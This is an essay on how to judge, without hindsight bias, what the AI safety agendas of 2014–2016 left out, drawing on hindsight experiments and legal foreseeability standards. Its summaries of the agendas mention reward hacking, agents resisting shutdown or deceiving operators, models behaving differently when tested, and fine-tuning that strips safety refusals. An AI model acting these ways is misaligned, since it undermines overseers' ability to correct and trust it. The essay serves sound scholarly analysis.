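# Judging what the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 left out, without hindsight bias

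## The four early agendas and the omissions charged to them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Between December 2014 and July 2016, when few people worked on the subject, researchers published four research agendas, which are documents that propose problems for others to work on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published two of them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published another, and machine-learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley wrote the fourth.

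AI has since developed in ways these authors did not plan for, and critics now point to risks missing from their lists. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the authors could have known. That is hard to judge from 2026, because hindsight bias makes events look more predictable once they have happened. A fair judge therefore has to assess each agenda using only what was known on the day it was published.

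### Four lists of problems

MIRI announced the first agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Its subject is superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They propose six topics, mostly for people at home in mathematics and logic. Four concern reliable reasoning:

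- how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself (realistic world models);
- what makes one available action better than another (decision theory);
- how to reason about logical facts that one lacks the time to work out (logical uncertainty);
- how to reason about a successor smarter than oneself (Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge).

The fifth topic is error tolerance, above all the design of agents with no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. The sixth is value learning, in which a system learns human preferences from data because nobody can write them all down. Soares and Fallenstein remark here that a system clever enough to work out its designers' goals need not adopt them, a point that bears on later disputes. They compare this to people who know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

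The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed less than three weeks later with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Over 8,000 people eventually signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The agenda itself, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), was attached to the letter and addressed the whole AI profession, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers. Its short-term list covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, along with four headings for computer scientists: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security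 against manipulation, and human control once the system is running. The long-term list applies the same four headings to systems that surpass people at most mental tasks.

A slightly different journal version of the January text appeared in the issue of *AI Magazine* dated 31 December 2015 and was posted online by its authors the next year. In this version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added the question of whether autonomous weapons would become the favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists. The January text already included the prediction that attackers would probably use machine learning in cyberattacks. Anyone who accuses these authors of ignoring misuse needs to check which version they are reading.

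The third agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came out in June 2016, and Olah (2016) presented it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. The paper addresses working machine-learning researchers and proposes experiments they could run immediately. Its subject is accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which this report will also use to explain how machines learn.

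In machine learning, a program learns a task from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The systems at issue are mostly neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these consist of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. In supervised learning, people supply examples along with the right answers. For instance, they label thousands of photographs "mess" or "no mess", and the robot's network learns to label new ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot tries actions without being given the right answer, receives a numerical reward when the office gets cleaner, and learns to repeat actions that led to a reward. Deep RL is RL in which a neural network does the learning.

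Amodei and colleagues describe five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job (negative side effects). It disables its own vision because it is rewarded when it sees no mess (reward hacking). It should throw out candy wrappers and put aside stray phones, but nobody has time to check each decision (scalable oversight). It puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (safe exploration). Strategies it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

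MIRI's second agenda is the latest of the four. The institute had given notice of it in May, when MIRI (2016) said that half its team would spend most of their time on the project for at least a year. The finished document followed on 27 July 2016, with MIRI's *New paper* (2016) as the announcement. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, assume that advanced AI will resemble the machine learning of their day, only far more capable. Of their eight topics, three keep people involved: getting a system to notice when its training leaves a case open, getting it to imitate humans at difficult tasks, and getting it to act in ways that an overseer can assess. The other five are meant for systems that act on their own:

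- goals about the state of the world, as opposed to the system's sensor readings;
- concepts that exclude odd borderline cases;
- measures of a system's impact on its surroundings;
- "mild" optimization, which stops when a goal is well enough achieved;
- designs that remove the incentive to deceive operators or compete for resources.

The agendas overlap a good deal. In its announcement, MIRI included a chart matching the problems in its two agendas with those of Amodei and colleagues, but warned that some of the matches were very rough.

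| MIRI, December 2014 | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | MIRI, July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Avoiding reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals |
| Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |
| Domesticity (low impact) | Avoiding negative side effects | Impact measures |
| No counterpart | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |

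The people overlapped too. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky signed FLI's letter, as did Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Russell and colleagues cite MIRI's first agenda, and Taylor and colleagues credit conversations with Christiano for some of their topics. These connections weaken the defence that a problem all four groups missed was probably hard to see. The shared omission would be decent evidence of that if the groups had been unconnected, but they read one another's work and talked to one another, so it may only mean that they shared a way of looking at things.

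### From reward to text prediction

People had good reason to be impressed by deep RL in 2016. Taylor and colleagues begin their case by citing recent progress, including a system that played many Atari games well and another that had beaten a human champion at Go, both with the help of RL. Amodei and colleagues list the growing promise of RL first among the trends that made safety work more pressing. They say they will focus on RL agents and supervised learning, but grant that other kinds of AI are possible.

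The other kind that came to matter was the language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself shows what comes next. A network trained on every cleaning manual, every tenant's complaint and every novel with a janitor in it could write sensible instructions for using a mop without ever having operated one.

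Developers call this first stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers from a cleaning company's help desk. They can also use RL at this stage, rewarding the model for answers that people prefer or for correct solutions to mathematics and programming tasks.

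In the development of the leading systems since about 2020, text prediction has come first and RL afterwards. The best-known account of what this meant for safety research is *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). Among people interested in general AI, janus argues, RL was the dominant approach of the 2010s, so theorists had thought hard about what a perfect reward-seeker would do and hardly at all about what a perfect text predictor would do. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the point through three designs that theorists of the time compared: agents, which pursue a goal unaided; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. In janus's view, language models are none of these. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that changed janus's mind, could write as a character with goals and then, given a different prompt, as that character's enemy.

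Janus admits to the same lapse, having trained small text-predicting networks in the 2010s without asking what would happen if they kept improving. The admission makes the criticism more generous, but Janus still made it after GPT-3. The agendas did mention predictive models in passing. Amodei and colleagues mention language models as programs that might confidently produce offensive text, and the journal version of FLI's priorities includes "powerful prediction systems" among those that the standard theory of agents describes badly. Neither mention led to a research problem about text prediction as a route to general AI.

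RL has become more prominent again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while a model is in use. An agenda written for reward-seeking agents may therefore have been a poor guide to the systems of 2021 but a better one to those of 2026.

### Six test cases

Critics have charged the agendas with many omissions. Six of them make good test cases because they differ so much in kind.

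1. Text prediction as a route to general AI: a network that only learns to continue text may end up able to reason and plan, and no agenda prepared for one.
2. Learned goals that differ from the training objective: a robot rewarded for clean offices might come to pursue something that merely accompanied clean offices during training, such as the smell of detergent.
3. Deliberate misuse: people can turn a system that works exactly as designed against others, and criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.
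4. Measurement of dangerous capabilities: developers need tests of what a system could do in the wrong circumstances, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists among the practices that the 2026 report highlights, and AAP adds that some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently.
5. Safety training that later training removes: a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and somebody else can fine-tune the refusals away.
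6. The moral status of AI systems: if such a system could have interests of its own, then harm done to it would count as well.

### Three possible verdicts

An omission here is a risk or problem that people later considered important but that an agenda does not include among its research problems. It is a foreseeable blind spot if a well-informed author could have avoided it with what was accessible at the time and the authors gave no reason for leaving it out. It is a declared exclusion if the authors named the problem and set it aside, with or without a reason. It is a paradigm gap if it follows from the kind of AI the authors expected and would not have mattered if that kind had prevailed.

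*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a critique from outside the six cases, shows how the verdicts work. It compares three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* with real failures. In one, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. Investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and found that its managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list is too narrow because it covers the machine but not the organisation around it.

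The crash cannot count against *Concrete Problems*, which was published 21 months earlier. Raji and Dobbe also discuss a fatal Tesla crash that took place on 7 May 2016, some weeks before the paper appeared, but they rely on official findings from 2017. However, they also cite 1997 research on how people come to rely too much on automation, which was available in 2016, so this part of their critique may identify a foreseeable blind spot. Their complaints about privacy concern a declared exclusion, since Amodei and colleagues name privacy as a separate field that they support but will not cover.

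An omission can also fall into more than one category. Amodei and colleagues list the misuse of machine learning, as "Abuse", among related problems outside their paper, so they partly declared this omission. But the misuse that now worries people often involves an assistant that will explain an attack to anyone who asks in plain English. A robot trained only with rewards for clean floors could not have explained anything, so that part of the omission looks more like a paradigm gap. The verdict can also differ between agendas, since Russell and colleagues listed autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

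## Experiments on hindsight and on ways to reduce it

To measure hindsight bias, a researcher needs two groups to judge the same event, with only one group knowing the outcome. Nobody can make this comparison for the agendas of 2014–2016, because everyone who might judge them today knows what became of AI. But psychologists have made it many times with wars, medical cases and lawsuits. Their results give some idea of how much hindsight is likely to shift a critic's judgement, and which precautions are worth taking.

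### The war in Nepal

Research on the bias grew quickly after Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war they were unlikely to know. According to the passage, the British in India began a campaign in November 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited them. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, where their enemies ran away, and they had trouble finding anyone to fight in the mountains.

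Twenty students read this passage and divided 100% among four possible endings. Four more groups of 20 read it with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. The sentence was false for three of these groups. Every student had to estimate how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this ending occurred |
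|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used the same design with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two people in psychotherapy. Counting repeats with different students, this gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The extra sentence shifted an ending's odds more when the ending had seemed less likely without it. Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending called it certain. A person can therefore sincerely accept that things might have gone differently and still overrate the chance of what happened, which makes the error easy to miss in oneself.

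The students also rated, from one to seven, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the outcome. One statement was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, compared with 4.28 from those who had read no ending and 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

This result may be the more troubling one for anyone reading old research agendas. The agendas contain stray sentences that now look prophetic, such as Soares and Fallenstein's remark that a clever system need not adopt the goals its designers intended, or Amodei and colleagues' passing mention of language models. In 2026, it is very hard to tell how much either sentence would have stood out among hundreds of others at the time.

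Nobody had asked the students to ignore the ending, so they may have treated it as useful information. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8. The third experiment is the closest to the task of a critic of the agendas, who has to reconstruct the judgement of somebody who did not know what was coming.

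Some of the shift could be legitimate. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge then hears of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably put the Gurkhas' chances above 50%. Nobody can say what the correct probability was for an event that happens only once. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for having no consistent approach to treating an outcome as evidence of the earlier risk. By the same reasoning, the success of language models is some evidence that they were already promising in 2016, but that evidence came too late to count against the people who wrote the agendas.

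### How large the effect is

Repeats of the experiment in which people try to ignore a known outcome have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found a clear effect, with a *d* of 0.60. *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that about 73% of the people who know the outcome score above the average of those who do not, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

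In a preregistered study, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as failed, along with another by Pinto (2024). The two attempts may not be independent, since both add depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's design and report their result in nearly the same words.

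It is unclear why the results differ so much, but the original results were already inconsistent. Among students who tried to ignore what they had read about the outcome of the Gurkha war, knowing the ending noticeably raised its estimated probability for only one of the four endings, and slightly lowered it for two. Fischhoff could think of no explanation other than chance. Nearly every account of hindsight bias retells this study, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that people cannot set a known outcome aside.

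The evidence for hindsight bias comes from many experiments, which two teams have pooled. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's judgements. They called this small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

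Both teams also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which have more in common with a research agenda. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people might make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from nobody to between 7% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. A critic of the agendas can therefore expect a moderate bias in one direction, which matters most where the verdict is close.

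### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In their review of the field, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of the bias.

Memory distortion is the belief that "I said it would happen". In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. According to Fischhoff, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened, and lower ones to the rest.

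Inevitability is the belief that "it had to happen", which is about the world rather than anyone's knowledge of it. Foreseeability is the belief that "I knew it would happen", or that I could have known. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the two beliefs diverged, but they acknowledge that the evidence is still limited.

The distinction is still useful for judging the agendas. If a researcher recalls worrying about language models in 2016, a dated email or blog post can confirm it. No evidence that simple can settle whether text prediction was bound to succeed. Even if it was, the authors may have had no way of knowing, because all the causes of an event can be present without anyone being able to predict the result. Even a convincing argument that the development was inevitable therefore does not show that the authors could have foreseen it.

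Roese and Vohs also write that the bias is stronger when a good story connects events so neatly that no other ending seems possible. The history of AI since 2016 is very easy to tell as such a story. The bias also grows with time, as people forget the details and remember the gist.

People's interests also affect their hindsight. Those who feel they were in control of something that went badly tend to say they couldn't have foreseen it, whereas bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. The people who wrote an agenda and those who criticize it may therefore err in opposite directions, and a writer's claim that they couldn't have known deserves some suspicion too. Janus's admission of having also overlooked text prediction is more credible because it goes against this pattern.

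People also tend to misremember when they came to believe something, placing it too early. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an ending as events unfolded. Afterwards they remembered fairly accurately how their confidence had risen, but placed each rise too early. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, report something similar with blurred pictures that gradually became clear. Once people knew what a picture showed, they thought they had recognised it sooner than they had. The events in the 2009 experiment lasted less than a minute, so it doesn't show how large the error would be over years. But an error of a few years would be enough to move the lesson of GPT-3 from 2020 to before the cut-off date of all four agendas.

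### When a good decision ends badly

Outcome bias is a separate problem that would remain even if a critic got all the probabilities right. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and monetary gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man survives in one version and dies in another.

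The risk was 8% in both versions, and the students understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. They therefore had no reason to revise the odds, which Fischhoff's students had done. But Baron and Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the person who made it as more competent, when the decision turned out well.

Outcome bias could lead a critic to mark down a 2016 agenda because language models came first, even if the critic accepts that deep RL was a sensible thing to prepare for at the time. The bias can also work in an agenda's favor. Soares and Fallenstein's comparison with contraceptives may seem deeper now that learned goals have become a serious concern, although the argument is no better than it was in 2014. One way to catch the bias is to imagine the same review written at different dates. If the grade changes while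 the document and the evidence available to its authors stay the same, the critic is judging the outcome. For example, a critic would probably have been harsher about agendas for reward-seeking agents in 2021 than in 2026, after the return of RL.

### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of blame. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show of about half an hour, in which actors argued over a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter, or risk a flood costing $1 million if ice and debris got stuck beneath it. The students had to apply a standard rule from negligence law, under which the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, since a tenth of $1 million is $100,000.

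In the foresight version, a planning committee was deciding whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight version, the city had decided against it, a barge had lodged under the bridge, the river had flooded a bakery, and its owner was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. The river had risen to dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in ten winters. A retired colleague thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years but could not recall any particular case.

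Only 6 of the 25 students in the foresight group (24%) would have hired the operator. In the hindsight group, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways things might have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable, so the advice made practically no difference.

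With so few students, the true gap between foresight and hindsight could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 55 percentage points. But another mock trial, by Hastie and colleagues (1999), found a gap in the same direction. In that case, a railway kept running despite an order to stop, and a train spilled toxic material. According to a summary in The Jury Expert, 67% of people who knew about the crash found the company negligent, while 33% of those who did not know about it would have stopped the trains.

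These gaps are much larger than one would expect from the pooled studies. The 10% threshold may explain part of the gap in the Duluth case. The two most common estimates of the chance of a flood were 5% and 15%, on either side of the threshold, so a small change in someone's estimate was enough to reverse the verdict. Judging whether something was foreseeable also involves a threshold, so a moderate bias could reverse the verdict in many close cases.

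Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge other explanations. The students may have decided first whether to blame the city and then picked a number to fit. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Or perhaps the students in the foresight group were the ones who got it wrong, because people underrate dangers that have not yet materialised. This last possibility matters for the agendas, because a gap between foresight and hindsight shows that knowing the outcome changes people's judgement, but not that the earlier judgement was sound. The agendas of 2016 may have shown too little imagination, and their critics may also be too confident.

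### What helps, and how much

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it hardly works. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments in which researchers told people about the bias, urged them to try harder, made the task more personal or rewarded unbiased answers, all without success. Fischhoff writes in the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have "no discernible effect", though helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might do some good. A critic's opening promise to avoid hindsight therefore does not reduce the bias by itself.

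Explaining how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs call this "consider-the-opposite" and regard it as consistently effective. In their main example, from 1988, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Some had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski think their version may have failed because the students in the Duluth trial were only advised to imagine other outcomes, whereas people in the successful experiments had to state reasons.

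The method can also backfire. People asked for ten ways things might have gone differently find the task difficult and conclude that the alternatives were far-fetched. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three at most. They also warn about alternatives that single out a cause. The thought "if she had trained harder, she would have won" makes the defeat easier to explain, and so makes it look more inevitable. "If only the authors had taken text prediction seriously" has the same form. A critic would do better to write down two concrete ways deep RL could have stayed ahead of language models.

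There is also some doubt about how well this remedy works. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies with a procedure meant to reduce the bias did not, on average, report smaller effects than studies without one. That average probably includes useless warnings along with better methods, so it does not refute the experiment with the physicians. Blank and colleagues reasonably conclude that some techniques work, but that a sizable reduction usually takes a lot of effort.

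The only way to eliminate hindsight bias completely may be to keep the outcome from the people judging. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by Wexler and Schopp (1989) to split trials, so that one jury would decide whether the defendant had been careless without learning what happened next. They see enormous practical difficulties, one of which is that a jury can guess from the existence of a lawsuit that something went wrong. The difficulty is worse for the agendas, because it would be hard to find someone who can follow a technical paper on machine learning but doesn't know how AI has developed since.

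*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on how hindsight bias spreads through writing, found that more biased authors write more distorted accounts, and that these accounts can increase their readers' bias. It therefore seems wise for critics to read the agendas before any later writing about them, and to note which omissions stand out on that first reading.

### From students to experts

Most of these experiments were done under conditions very different from those of an AI researcher judging a document from 2016. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on events they knew nothing about and had no stake in. The researcher knows the field, may know the document's authors, and has had ten years to think about what happened.

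It is uncertain whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task made a difference, but Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault and colleagues, who later collected a larger pool of effects, found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias. Experienced baseball players remembered their predictions of where a ball would land better than novices did, but physicians and surgeons have shown the bias when judging medical cases. Roese and Vohs suggest that the important factor is quick, clear feedback, which weather forecasters get and political experts do not. People who predict the long-term risks of AI surely get feedback more like that of the political experts.

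Unlike students in a laboratory, experts may also be biased by years of learning about their field. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values for other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the bias seems to accompany real learning. An AI researcher has had ten years of such learning, so setting aside one fact, such as the success of GPT-3, would leave all the others in place.

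The experiments also leave out the hardest part of writing the agendas, which was thinking of the possibilities. Fischhoff's students were given four possible endings, so even those who did not know what had happened could see the true one on the list. A reader today might wrongly believe that they would have given text prediction a 20% chance, or that they would have thought of it at all. These experiments measure only the first mistake, and the second could well be larger.

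The nearest substitute for Fischhoff's uninformed students is therefore the papers, plans and forecasts that people wrote before each agenda's cut-off date, which cannot contain hindsight. But a critic in 2026 still chooses which of them to read and quote, and knowing the outcome can strongly affect that choice, as the sentence about the cautious British officers illustrates.

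## Standards of foreseeability from law and history

A critic who knows how AI developed can usually find an old paper that seems to have predicted it. Courts face a similar difficulty when they decide what an inventor or manufacturer could have known years earlier, and historians face it routinely. Patent law, product-liability law and historical method each offer a standard for such judgements. None fits research agendas exactly, but together they provide most of a workable procedure.

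### What an ordinary practitioner would have found obvious

In American law, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Judges and jurors decide this years later, with the finished invention in front of them. Hindsight makes the invention look obvious, just as it makes an omission from an old agenda look careless.

In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the US Supreme Court set out how courts should decide whether an invention was obvious. A court first establishes what people already knew, which lawyers call the prior art. It then works out how the invention differs from the prior art and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was, and judges obviousness against that background. The court may also consider circumstantial evidence, such as whether an industry had long needed the invention and whether others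 had tried to make it and failed.

One of the inventions in the case was a cap for insecticide bottles that held down a built-in sprayer and stopped leaks during shipping. The industry had wanted such a cap for years, another firm had tried to make one without complete success, and the product sold well. The justices still struck down the patent, because a 1953 patent on pouring spouts had already disclosed a very similar seal. The owner objected that pouring spouts were a different field, but the justices replied that the inventor's problem had been how to close a container, which was not specific to insecticides. It made no difference to them that nobody had looked up the 1953 patent, since a search would have found it. They also disregarded attempts that had failed before that patent existed.

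Much of this applies to the agendas. Someone writing about attacks on AI systems in 2016 could be expected to know some computer security, even if the machine-learning journals rarely covered it, and failing to look for it is no excuse. Pointing out that other capable people missed the same problem is a good defence only if those people had the relevant knowledge.

Most inventions combine things that already exist, and combining them looks easy once somebody has done it. The appeals court for patent cases therefore developed a further test, described by the Congressional Research Service. To prove that a combination was obvious, a challenger had to show that something had pointed towards it at the time, whether a hint in the prior art, the nature of the problem, or the knowledge of people in the field.

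The US Supreme Court loosened this test in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a dispute over an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. The justices unanimously reversed a decision in favour of the patent's owner. According to the excerpts in KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*, they warned against giving published articles too much weight, because people in many fields rarely discuss techniques that are obvious to them. *Nonobviousness in the Twenty-First Century*, a chapter on the case, adds that the justices told courts to beware of hindsight but refused to let rigid rules exclude common sense.

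*Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) compared decisions before and after this ruling. Courts found inventions obvious substantially more often afterwards, and the change was greater in the trial courts than in the appeals court. These figures cannot show how many of the additional findings were correct. Some probably corrected for an overly generous rule, but others may have resulted from hindsight that the old test would have prevented.

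The older, stricter test seems safer for judging the agendas. Text-generating programs and email fraud both existed in 2016, but they amount to a warning only if someone at the time had a reason to connect them. A critic with ten years of hindsight can call almost any such connection common sense. Researchers may not have written down what they all found obvious, so a lack of published warnings does not prove that nobody could have seen a problem. But a critic who relies on an unwritten reason should at least be able to name someone who acted on it.

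Experiments suggest that this caution is necessary. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) found that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than other legal judgements. Warning jurors about the bias did not help, just as it had not helped in the mock trial about the Duluth drawbridge. According to an August 2006 post on the patent law site 271 Blog, jurors were just as biased when they decided as a group, and judges were no better. Patent examiners, who make these decisions for a living, did better by only 0.2 standard deviations, so expertise may not protect AI researchers from the bias either.

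Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* then tested how people decide when they have to look for a reason to combine the parts. According to a November 2006 post on 271 Blog, Mandel concluded that the most viable remedy was to separate the question of obviousness from the rest of the trial where possible, and that this produced far more accurate decisions than existing methods.

Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a similar idea for expert witnesses that the English judge Lord Justice Arnold proposed as "sequential unmasking". The experts first explain what people in the field generally knew. They then read the prior art and say which steps it would have made obvious to someone with a given problem. They see the patent only after answering. A critic of the agendas cannot forget GPT-3, but can still work in this order and can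 ask a helper to collect old papers without saying which omission is in dispute.

### What a producer could have discovered

European law on defective products sets a much higher standard than ordinary skill. Under a 1985 directive, producers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the producers were not careless. Under the "development risks defence", a producer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not make it possible to discover the defect.

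The European Court of Justice considered the meaning of this defence in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British version of the law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission complained that this turned the defence into an ordinary test of carelessness. The judges dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in that way. They also explained that, under the European standard, a producer has to take account of the most advanced knowledge in any industry, regardless of what it knew itself or what its competitors usually did, provided that knowledge was accessible when the product went on sale.

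The judges left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. The best-known guidance comes from Advocate General Tesauro, who advised them on the case. Mr Justice Burton quotes Tesauro's opinion in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001). Tesauro compares an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro argues that it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian study. The test is whether the information had a realistic chance of reaching the people concerned.

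Burton was unsure about the example, since Manchuria might be famous for the product at issue. He preferred to apply the exception to unpublished research that a company keeps to itself. The two readings can lead to different verdicts on the agendas. A blog post from 2015 with twenty readers was public, so Burton's reading might count it against the authors, whereas Tesauro's probably would not. Tesauro's is closer to the standard of what a competent author could realistically have found and understood. But if the authors had read the post, it should count against them, even though the European defence ignores what an individual producer actually knew.

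*The development risks defence*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, argues that online search and translation have made the Manchurian example obsolete. A search for studies on measles and encephalitis would have turned up a few hundred papers in 2000, and now turns up tens of thousands. The difficulty now is picking out the sound study. AI researchers already had this problem in 2016, when they could find almost any paper or blog post within seconds if they knew what to look for.

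Burton's case also shows why a critic should not adopt the whole defence. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), 114 people sued after blood transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors had known since the 1970s that between 1% and 3% of donated blood in the UK carried the infection, but no test for it existed until 1989. Burton ruled that the blood authority could not use the defence once it knew of the risk, even if it had no way of telling which bags were infected. His judgment also describes a 1999 case in which an Amsterdam court accepted the defence against a patient who had caught HIV from a donor whose infection was too recent for any test to detect.

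Burton's rule makes sense for deciding who should pay for an injury, but it would be unfair to authors choosing research problems, who have to consider whether research could do anything about a risk as well as whether the risk exists. Tesauro's view of dissenting opinions would be harsher still. He thought one isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous was enough to defeat the defence, because that opinion may later become the accepted one. By that standard almost every omission was foreseeable, since nearly everything about AI has been predicted by somebody.

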